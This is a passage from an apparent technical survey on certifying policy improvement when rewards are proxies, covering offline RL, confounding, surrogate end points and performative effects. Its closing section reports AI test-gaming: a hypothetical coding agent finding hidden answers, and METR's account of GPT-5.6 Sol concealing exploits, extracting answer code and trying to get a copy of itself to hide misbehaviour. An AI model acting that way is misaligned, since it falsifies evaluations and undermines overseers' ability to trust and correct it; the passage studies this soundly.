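The first condition gives the clearest protection against extremal Goodhart. The previous section's bound on the proxy error had to hold for every state-action pair, but this one has to hold only for the pairs in the data, which people can at least sample and check. In the version of the support example without flattery, $\varepsilon_1$ is 0, and a pessimistic method finds the best policy.

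Even this version offers less when the proxy is arbitrary. A zero reward would leave the method free to choose any mix of ordinary and thorough replies, and a negated reward would make it choose only ordinary ones. Ordinary replies solve 50% of problems, which is 0.2 below the best policy, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 for arbitrary rewards. The theorem implies an improvement on the baseline only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the baseline's own distance from the best policy, which is 0.12 here. The method could therefore do worse than the baseline, but by at most 0.08.

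More generally, a policy that stays within the support has a true return of at least the lowest true reward in it. If 2% of the baseline's replies are flattering, that minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.5. Li and colleagues mention this kind of case, in which an expert who takes a very bad action with small probability produces data that are fine for copying but have no positive bias.

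Positive bias is defined in terms of the true reward, so a log that lacks the true reward can't show whether the condition holds. Li and colleagues propose an estimate, but it requires training with the three wrong rewards and measuring the worst resulting policy on the true reward. If the best score is 100, the estimate for ATAC is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, on the hopper's medium data and about 1.7 on the halfcheetah's medium-expert data. These estimates may still be too optimistic, because three wrong rewards don't cover every way a proxy can be wrong.

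### When the data do not protect

Wide coverage weakens the effect. The halfcheetah medium-expert data include episodes with scores from 0 to nearly 100, all of the same length, so a policy can stay within the data and still be bad. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can even hurt when no good reward is available, contrary to the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible. More varied data make it possible to certify larger changes on the proxy, but they also remove some of the protection against its errors.

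The bias can also be negative. Suppose the support assistant held longer conversations, and the log stopped whenever it passed a customer to a human colleague. A pessimistic method would avoid passing customers on, even if those colleagues solved most of the difficult problems, because it would have no data on what happened next. Correct rewards for the logged replies would not fix this. Li and colleagues give the warning in general terms, and add that pessimistic algorithms can pick up social biases from data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily correct them.

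Someone who controls the reward labels can also cause harm deliberately. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack that makes good policies within the data look bad and bad ones look good. A pessimistic algorithm then settles on a poor policy that the data cover well. The paper tested the attack on several standard algorithms using datasets from D4RL, the benchmark that includes the hopper, so coming from that benchmark does not protect a dataset.

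In theory, if the data cover only safe states and some safe policy stays among them, a pessimistic algorithm should rarely visit unsafe states, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues tested this with the pessimistic algorithm ATAC on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, while the best specialised method for each dataset, which had access to the costs, did so on seven. But on two of the tasks where the robot has to drive in circles, ATAC's cost was nearly six times the limit. The theorem leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, which seems to matter for these tasks.

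Later researchers mostly accept the effect and try to keep it out of their experiments. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains policies on the same three wrong rewards and treats a dataset as unsuitable for testing reward learning if the policies still do well. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets on which random or constant rewards do not work, so even within one benchmark the protection depends on how the data was collected.

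The protection also depends on the algorithm. In a simulated emergency-braking task, *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that zero-reward labels had little effect on the BPPO algorithm but clearly affected IQL and CQL. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that algorithms largely ignore the reward when the data comes only from experts. On most of its tasks, however, IQL with the true reward performed best and IQL with zero rewards performed worst, so the reward usually mattered.

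Like the certificates, this protection assumes that the environment does not change. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that policies learned offline can become brittle when the dynamics or rewards change after data collection.

A company can make some deliberate use of this mechanism. Suppose it sets SPIBB to keep flattering replies at the baseline's 2% however many of them appear in the log. With 10,000 conversations, the method would then still solve 69% of problems instead of 20%. SPIBB's certificate would still apply, because a policy that changes less than the copying rule allows still obeys it. The company wouldn't need to know how often flattery solves a problem, but it would need to suspect that thumbs-up ratings overstate its value.

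## What if the true objective is unknown but lies in a known set of rewards?

Freezing the share of flattering replies works only if the company already suspects that thumbs-up ratings overstate the value of those replies. Without that suspicion, it can list every reward it thinks could be the true one and require the new policy to be no worse than the baseline under all of them. The certificate then covers the true reward if it is on the list, even if nobody knows which one it is.

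### One guarantee for each signal

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend SPIBB to logs that record several reward signals $r_1, \dots, r_d$. Their method looks for a policy that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}, r_k) \ge J(\pi_{\text{base}}, r_k) - \zeta \ \text{ for every } k\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The user gives each signal a non-negative weight, and the method maximises the weighted sum of returns among the policies it considers safe. The guarantee is that no signal's return should fall by more than $\zeta$, whatever weights the user chooses. A guarantee on the weighted sum alone would let a large gain on one signal hide a loss on another.

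The certificate also covers every non-negative weighting of the signals. If the true reward is $R = \sum_k \lambda_k r_k$ with unknown weights $\lambda_k \ge 0$, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}, R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R) = \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}, r_k) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, r_k)\big) \ge -\zeta \sum_k \lambda_k$$

The probability refers to all the signals together, so this holds for all weightings at once. The Farkas argument used earlier for a single proxy shows that, with exact returns and $\zeta = 0$, being no worse on every signal guarantees being no worse on the true reward only if the true reward is a non-negative weighting of the signals, apart from the same shaping and bonus terms as before.

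The method keeps Soft-SPIBB's limit on policy changes. It also requires that, in every state of the estimated model, the new policy's actions be at least as good on average as the baseline's for each signal. Adding signals widens the margin of error only slightly, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Satija and colleagues adapt high-confidence policy improvement similarly, by testing each signal at an error rate of $\delta/d$.

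They tested both methods on 100 random ten-by-ten grids with pits. One signal rewarded reaching a goal quickly and the other penalised time spent in pits. Optimising the weighted sum alone often left the policy worse than the baseline on at least one signal, regardless of the amount of data. Both safe methods stayed below the permitted failure rate of 10% at every log size, although MO-SPIBB failed more often with a loose limit on policy changes.

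The second experiment used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The first signal was +100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The second subtracted 10 whenever the policy chose a treatment that clinicians had used fewer than ten times in that patient state. The table gives estimated returns and shows the second signal as a penalty.

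| Weights (survival, rare treatments) | Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians (baseline) | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| 1, 0 | Weighted sum only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| 1, 0 | MO-SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| 1, 1 | Weighted sum only | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| 1, 1 | MO-SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | Weighted sum only | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1 | MO-SPIBB | 76.1 | 0.07 |

The policy with the 97.7 return recommended vasopressors in 562 of the 722 patient states where clinicians usually give none, while the MO-SPIBB policy with equal weights did so in 93. All these returns are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that the policies are ready for use.

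MO-SPIBB met both limits with every weighting, but it didn't always find the best policy within them. With all the weight on survival, the survival return rose by only 1.3 points, although the equal-weight policy was much better on both signals.

Deleting rare treatments from the data is simpler than penalising them, but it can produce worse policies. When Satija and colleagues deleted every treatment that appeared fewer than 100 times, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 11.3 on survival. Keeping those treatments in the data and penalising them through a separate signal gave a score of 86.8.

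### Playing against the worst weighting

The same idea works when the log contains no rewards. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and whether it has hit anything, with unknown weights. The learner watches an expert, whose policy serves as the baseline.

An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng matched the expert's average score on each feature. The learner then does almost as well as the expert under any weights, but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire instead look for the policy with the largest gain over the expert under the worst possible weights:

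$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[J(\pi, w \cdot \phi) - J(\pi_E, w \cdot \phi)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and the weights $w$ are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the opponent moves first. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's, so $v^*$ is never negative. It is positive if some policy beats the expert's on every feature.

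To solve the game, the algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight away from the features on which that policy does well, and repeats. It outputs a random mixture of all the policies it finds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mixture's return is at least the expert's plus $v^*$, minus a tolerance. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so at $\delta = 0.05$, going from 3 features to 300 only about doubles it.

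In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm with a deliberately bad expert that drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, causing 2.23 collisions per second. The matching algorithm reproduced this behavior exactly, while theirs drove at medium speed with no collisions. When the expert drove fast and ignored collisions, their algorithm kept the speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

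These gains come from knowing the sign of each feature, for example that collisions are bad. If the sign is unknown, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. But doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, because any gain on a feature is a loss on its negative. The learner can then only imitate the expert.

Later papers allow other sets of weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) states the same goal for any convex set. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) reduces a worst-case problem over a set with flat sides to solving ordinary decision processes with known rewards. The computation is therefore manageable, and choosing the set is harder.

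### How the gain shrinks as the set widens

Suppose the support company also records whether a customer goes a week without writing again. This happens after 60% of ordinary replies, 70% of thorough ones and 30% of flattering ones, so the baseline's rate is 0.634. In this example, the true reward is 0.3 times the thumbs-up rate plus 1.4 times this new rate, minus 0.49, but the company doesn't know these weights.

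The table shows which policies are no worse than the baseline under every reward in the set, assuming the log is large enough for sampling error to be negligible. The guaranteed gain is the largest gain any policy can achieve under its worst reward in the set, when the absolute values of the weights sum to 1.

| Set of possible rewards | Policies that survive | Guaranteed gain | True gain of the survivors |
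|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up only | All with a thumbs-up rate of at least 0.588, including always flattering | 0.312 | −0.374 to 0.126 |
| Any non-negative weights on the two signals | All that match or beat the baseline on both signals, including always thorough | 0.066 | 0 to 0.126 |
| The second signal's weight may be negative | Mixtures of the baseline and a policy that is 83.5% thorough and 16.5% flattering | 0 | 0 to 0.044 |
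| Both weights may be negative | The baseline | 0 | 0 |

The second row rules out the harmful policies without losing the best one. But a company that put all its weight on thumbs-up and used MO-SPIBB would get the 83.5–16.5 policy, which solves only about 62% of problems. Syed and Schapire's worst-case rule would choose the always-thorough policy, which solves 70%.

In the third row, the company is unsure what the second signal means, since a customer who doesn't write again may have solved the problem or given up. A surviving policy must therefore leave that rate unchanged, which rules out the always-thorough policy because it raises the rate. The set contains the true reward in each of the last three rows, so widening it beyond the second row adds no protection and loses most of the available gain.

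### Rewards within an angle of the proxy

A company with only one signal could build a set of rewards around it. Karwowski and colleagues do this using the angle between rewards. They treat each reward function as a vector with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and remove the part that doesn't affect how policies rank, such as a constant added to every reward. Two rewards rank all policies identically at an angle of 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

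The same picture explains why the true return often rises and then falls. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid shape with flat faces. An optimiser that starts inside it moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward, and the true return rises too if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face. It still gains proxy reward, but the true return may now fall. After each later turn, the optimiser gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, and the risk that the true return falls increases.

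Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. If the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, the optimiser should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}, \tilde R) - J(\pi_i, \tilde R)}{\lVert \mu_{\pi_{i+1}} - \mu_{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M\tilde R \rVert$$

where $M\tilde R$ is the proxy's arrow after the irrelevant part has gone. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. For a step at an angle $\alpha$ to the proxy's arrow, it equals $\cos\alpha$ times the length of the arrow. The true reward may point up to $\theta$ further away, so the true return could fall once $\alpha + \theta$ exceeds 90°, which is when $\cos\alpha$ drops below $\sin\theta$.

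For angles up to 90°, the underlying theorem applies to any two policies, so it can also compare a new policy with a baseline. The new policy is at least as good as the baseline under every reward within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy exactly when its gain in proxy reward, divided by its distance from the baseline, is at least the right-hand side.

The rule prevented every fall in the true return in their experiments. The price was a loss of between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, with smaller losses when $\theta$ was small. For rewards whose arrows have length 1, they also bound the regret:

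$$J(\pi^*, R) - J(\pi_n, R) \le \text{diameter} - \lVert \mu_{\pi_n} - \mu_{\pi_0} \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_n$ is the policy where the optimiser stops, and the diameter is the greatest distance between two occupancy measures. No policy can lose more than the diameter anyway, so the bound adds little when the optimiser stops near its starting point.

The rule can still be needed when the rewards differ only slightly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward $M$ for reaching a goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy matches the true reward except that it also gives $M/20$ in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. The best policy under the proxy stays in that state forever.

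In the support example, the rule fails because no reasonable $\theta$ would include the true reward. For an assistant that replies only once, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, with each kind of reply counted equally. This correlation is about −0.60, so the angle is 127°. A company that looked only at the baseline's traffic, where the correlation is +0.60, might guess 45°.

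At 45°, the always-flattering policy passes the test and the always-thorough policy fails. The first passes up to 66°, the second only up to 28°. The set is centred on the proxy, so widening it first removes policies that move in directions other than the proxy's, including the best policy here. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if $\theta$ is too small, the result can be as bad as optimising without the rule. They suggest estimating $\theta$ from the way the proxy was learned or from expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

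### What the set leaves out

A certificate doesn't protect things people care about that are missing from the company's set, however the company builds it. Suppose customers also value their time, and the company could score replies for time saved, giving 0.8 to ordinary replies, 0.5 to thorough ones and 0.7 to flattering ones. The always-thorough policy passes on both existing signals, but the time score falls from 0.678 to 0.5. If time matters enough, the certified policy is worse than the baseline.

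Adding the third signal, time, would reveal this, but the three scores add up to 1.9 for every kind of reply. Any policy that gains on one signal must lose on another, so only the baseline avoids a loss. The company can get a guarantee that covers time only by keeping the baseline.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such an omission does unlimited damage. In its model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot optimises a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. If the robot settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy.

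That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on the level of utility in question.

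The first condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of resource put into an attribute adds less utility than the last, under some further technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommendation system. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens when the proxy includes any other pair of attributes.

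The theorem applies to a proxy with any number of attributes, as long as one is missing, so guarantees on a long list of signals would not prevent this. It applies less directly to certificates, because the robot in the model has no baseline to stay close to and can keep optimizing the proxy forever. SPIBB can only shift probability among actions that the baseline already takes, which limits how far an omitted attribute can fall.

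Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider holding every ignored attribute at its current value. A suitably chosen proxy then equals true utility, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard for a large and unknown set of attributes. Another option is to let people change the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. But if the robot may waste resources, it could wreck an ignored attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, so the choice with the best worst case is to switch it off at once. This prevents any loss but also any gain, as does a set that leaves only the baseline.

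A better guarantee requires a robot that lowers an ignored attribute only to raise one in the proxy. People can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small proxy gains then raise true utility, and that people can repeat such steps if they update the proxy before the robot moves too far. Combining these updates with freezing the ignored attributes does better still and converges to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy contains only the attributes with the highest and lowest utility per unit of resource, so people must be able to compare all the attributes, including the ones the proxy leaves out.

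## What if acting on the proxy breaks its link to the outcome?

A list of possible rewards protects the support company only if sending a reply to more customers has the effect that the log suggests. The log records what happened while the baseline chose the replies, and a new policy changes which customers get which reply. A certificate assumes that the thumbs-up rate will still respond as the log suggests, and it doesn't address whether a higher rate achieved this way would come with more solved problems.

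### When the log hides why the baseline acted

So far, a program has picked the assistant's replies, with probabilities that depend only on what the log records. Suppose instead that human agents wrote the logged replies and could tell whether a customer was patient or in a hurry, which the log doesn't show. Half of the customers are patient. The agents sent thorough replies to 60% of the patient customers and 20% of the hurried ones, which makes 40% overall, as before. Of the customers who got a thorough reply, 85% of the patient customers and 25% of the hurried customers gave it a thumbs-up.

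In a typical log of 1,000 conversations, 300 patient customers got a thorough reply and 255 of them clicked thumbs-up. Of the 100 hurried customers who got a thorough reply, 25 clicked. That makes 280 clicks for 400 thorough replies, a rate of 0.70. Importance weighting, which reweights the log to estimate a policy that nobody has run, gives each click a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and predicts a rate of 0.70 for always sending the thorough reply. The correct weights are 1/0.6 for patient customers and 1/0.2 for hurried ones, which give an estimate of 0.55. A safety test that used the 0.70 estimate would certify this policy as an improvement on the baseline's 0.588, but the policy would lower the thumbs-up rate. A longer log would make the 0.70 estimate more precise without correcting it.

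Statisticians call the customer's patience a hidden confounder because it affects both the choice of reply and the result. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out that earlier work on safe policy improvement, including work by Thomas and colleagues and by Petrik and colleagues, doesn't consider hidden confounders. A company can avoid the problem by letting a program choose replies at random with known probabilities. Hospital records lack this protection because doctors act on things they see but never write down.

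The main example is hormone replacement therapy. The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomised trial side by side. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among treated women that the researchers stopped that arm early. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, habits that were not recorded. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

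### A certificate that allows for hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou keep the reweighting but treat the weights as uncertain. Let $e$ be the probability of the logged action given what the log records, and let $e^*$ be the probability given also the result that this action would produce for this person. They assume that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

The assumption is that hidden information can multiply or divide the odds of the action by at most $\Gamma$. At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more of it. If the ordinary weight is $w = 1/e$, the true weight lies between $1 + (w-1)/\Gamma$ and $1 + \Gamma(w-1)$.

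In the worst case for the always-thorough policy, every click gets the lowest allowed weight and every missing click gets the highest. The table shows the resulting thumbs-up rate for a log large enough that sampling error is negligible.

| $\Gamma$ | Weight on a click | Weight on a missing click | Worst-case thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.65 |
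| 1.5 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 0.59 |
| 1.83 | 1.82 | 3.75 | 0.53 |

The agents' own rate of 0.588 comes directly from the log, so it needs no reweighting. The worst-case estimate for the always-thorough policy stays above that rate up to a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5. In this example the agents' knowledge of who was patient corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of 1.83, so a company that allowed only for a $\Gamma$ of 1.2 would certify a policy that does worse than its agents.

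The full method searches for the policy with the best worst-case change from the baseline, over all the allowed weights. As in robust baseline regret, both policies face the same worst case. Kallus and Zhou count outcomes as losses, so lower is better, and they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V(\pi_{\text{base}}) \;\le\; \max_{W}\ \hat R(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{base}}; W) \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

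where $V$ is a policy's average loss, $\hat R$ is the estimated change in loss under weights $W$, and $n$ is the number of cases. If the search includes the baseline, whose change is zero, the maximum for the chosen policy can't be above zero. The new policy can then do more harm than the baseline only by the last term, which plays the part of the tolerance $\zeta$ and shrinks as the log grows. The range of allowed weights does not shrink.

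The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded, that everyone has at least some minimum chance of receiving each treatment, and that the policies are limited in complexity. It also assumes that the real confounding stays within $\Gamma$, which no amount of logged data can confirm.

### The hormone therapy test

Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial, which assigned the therapy at random. The baseline policy treated nobody. The loss was systolic blood pressure minus a bonus for treatment, representing relief from menopausal symptoms. They made up the bonus and varied it from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

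With a bonus of 0.93, two standard methods that ignore hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody. The robust method beat the baseline by up to 0.47 points when $\Gamma$ was between about 1.15 and 1.25. It did worse than the baseline by up to 0.25 points when $\Gamma$ was 1.13 or below, and by up to 0.08 points when $\Gamma$ was between 1.28 and 1.38. The smaller differences may be noise, but the method helped only in a narrow range of $\Gamma$. With larger bonuses, when treating almost everyone was right, the robust method did worse than a standard one because it treated fewer people.

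To choose $\Gamma$, they suggest removing one recorded variable at a time and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Except for a few variables such as age, most changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so they recommend guarding against a $\Gamma$ of up to about 1.2. This is reasonable if the missing variables matter no more than the typical recorded one. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) still describes the choice of $\Gamma$ as unresolved.

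Later work has improved the method without removing that assumption. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) criticizes the original for lacking an explicit formula for its bounds and for using data inefficiently. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same limit on the odds to long sequences of decisions.

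The loss in the experiment was itself a proxy. It measured blood pressure, while the real trial had stopped because of its heart disease results, so a policy could pass a test based on blood pressure and still cause heart attacks.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Something close to that happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats seemed sensible. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether doing this with encainide, flecainide or moricizine saved lives.

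The trial's design leaves little doubt that the drugs moved the proxy in the patients it compared. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and checked heart recordings to see whether the extra beats subsided. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 (75%) responded, and only they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo for the main comparison. Random assignment also rules out hidden confounding as an explanation for a difference in deaths.

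Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), with about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The drugs were meant to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but 33 of these occurred on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A second trial continued testing the third drug but also ended early, in 1992, because of higher mortality (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*).

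Staying within the data might not have helped. The US had approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder, so medical records could have included many patients who took it. A method that used suppression of extra heartbeats as its reward could then have certified wider use of the drug.

The harm depended on the patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply, and argues that later guidelines extended the ban to kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. The result therefore shows that suppressing extra beats was a bad guide to survival in these patients, not that it is always harmful.

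### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate end point. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the true outcome, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses a looser definition, in which the surrogate only has to be associated with better outcomes.

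The looser version is easy to produce with the support assistant. Suppose the company writes a new version of the assistant that shortens the instructions and adds a warm closing line, then randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each version.

| | Baseline | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who click thumbs-up | 588 of 1,000 (58.8%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Problems solved among those who click | 441 of 588 (75%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |
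| Problems solved among those who don't | 133 of 412 (32%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| **Problems solved overall** | **574 of 1,000 (57.4%)** | **480 of 1,000 (48%)** |

Within each version, customers who click are much more likely to have had their problem solved. The new version does raise the thumbs-up rate, and a certificate based on this experiment would be correct. But the shorter instructions solve fewer problems in both groups of customers, and the extra clicks don't make up for that.

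Chen and colleagues' stricter version can occur even if the treatment has no side effects. Suppose the company's proxy is the share of customers who finish reading a help article. Finishing it solves the problem for the 10% of customers who are beginners and makes no difference to the others. At present all the beginners finish it and nobody else does. A new layout stops every beginner from finishing but gets 30% of the others to finish. The share who finish rises from 10% to 27%, and finishing helps on average, but the beginners' problems now go unsolved and nobody else is better off.

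Chen and colleagues write that the directions of the treatment's effect on the proxy and the proxy's effect on the true outcome don't determine the direction of the treatment's effect on that outcome. The paradox can't happen if the treatment doesn't lower the proxy for anyone, a higher proxy doesn't hurt anyone, and the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. The help-article layout violates the first condition because it lowers the proxy for beginners. The heart drugs probably violated the third by affecting survival through another route.

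These conditions are demanding, and no one can verify them from a log of the proxy alone. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test on observed data, which is an advantage over earlier criteria. But testing how the proxy relates to the true outcome requires some data on the true outcome, and the support company has none.

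### When people react to the measure

People can also change the link after deployment. The certificates assume that the world works the same way after deployment as it did when the data were logged, but customers who learn how the company uses their clicks may start clicking differently.

Suppose the company adopts the mix of 98% thorough and 2% flattering replies, which has a thumbs-up rate of 0.704 and solves 69% of problems. It also starts passing every customer who doesn't click thumbs-up to a human colleague. A quarter of the customers who would have clicked notice this and stop clicking so they can reach a person. The rate falls to 0.528, well below the baseline's 0.588, although the replies solve as many problems as before. If the company instead gave loyalty points for a thumbs-up, the rate would rise but the replies would solve no more problems.

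*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such reactions to predictive models. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. Credit scoring is a common example. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes customers who change their financial behaviour to get a better score until the model no longer works.

The usual response is to retrain on new data, and Perdomo and colleagues ask where this leads. They call a model $\theta$ performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

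$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta')\big]$$

"Performative Prediction" gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model $\theta$, one that minimizes the expected loss $\ell$ on $D(\theta)$, the distribution of data once $\theta$ is in use. For the support company, this would make the estimated thumbs-up rate accurate again. But if customers clicked to collect points, the stable policy would only be the best one for getting those clicks.

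A short pilot may not reveal the reaction either. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) notes that groups learn about and adapt to a new model at different speeds, so the data may keep shifting even if the institution leaves the model unchanged.

### When the policy games the test

A capable policy may manipulate the measure itself. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged that its models were not powerful enough to do this, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

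A safety test on held-out data would not prevent this. Suppose the company wants to replace a coding agent that completes 60% of its tasks. The new agent passes 800 of 1,000 held-out tasks, 250 of them by finding the hidden answers. Counting those 250 as successes gives a rate of 80%, with a 95% lower bound of about 78%. Leaving them out gives 550 of 750, or 73%, with a lower bound of about 71%. Either rule would certify an improvement, but counting the 250 as failures gives 55%, which is worse than the old agent. Holding out tasks doesn't help because the new agent's way of getting past the checker also works on tasks it hasn't seen.

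METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

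METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks, it concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

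| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours lie outside each other's confidence intervals. The intervals account for uncertainty from the limited set of tasks, but not for the choice of scoring rule. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several long tasks that were among the most informative. METR regards none of the figures as a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where it trusts its tasks. The usual rule also has limits, since it works only for cheating that METR detects and may underestimate a model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly.

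METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also thinks that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured cheating rate depends partly on the test.

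METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was overt, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. It would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that determining whether a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour better requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

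## What would have to be measured to certify the true objective itself?

The support company's certificates all concern thumbs-up ratings, because its log contains no other result. The company can fix this directly by taking a random sample of the new policy's conversations, finding out whether each reply solved the customer's problem, and running the safety test on those answers. The certificate's mathematics stays the same, with the true reward $R$ replacing the proxy on both sides. Collecting the answers is the expensive part, since staff may have to phone each customer a week later.

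### How many conversations to audit

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of audits needed per policy is approximately

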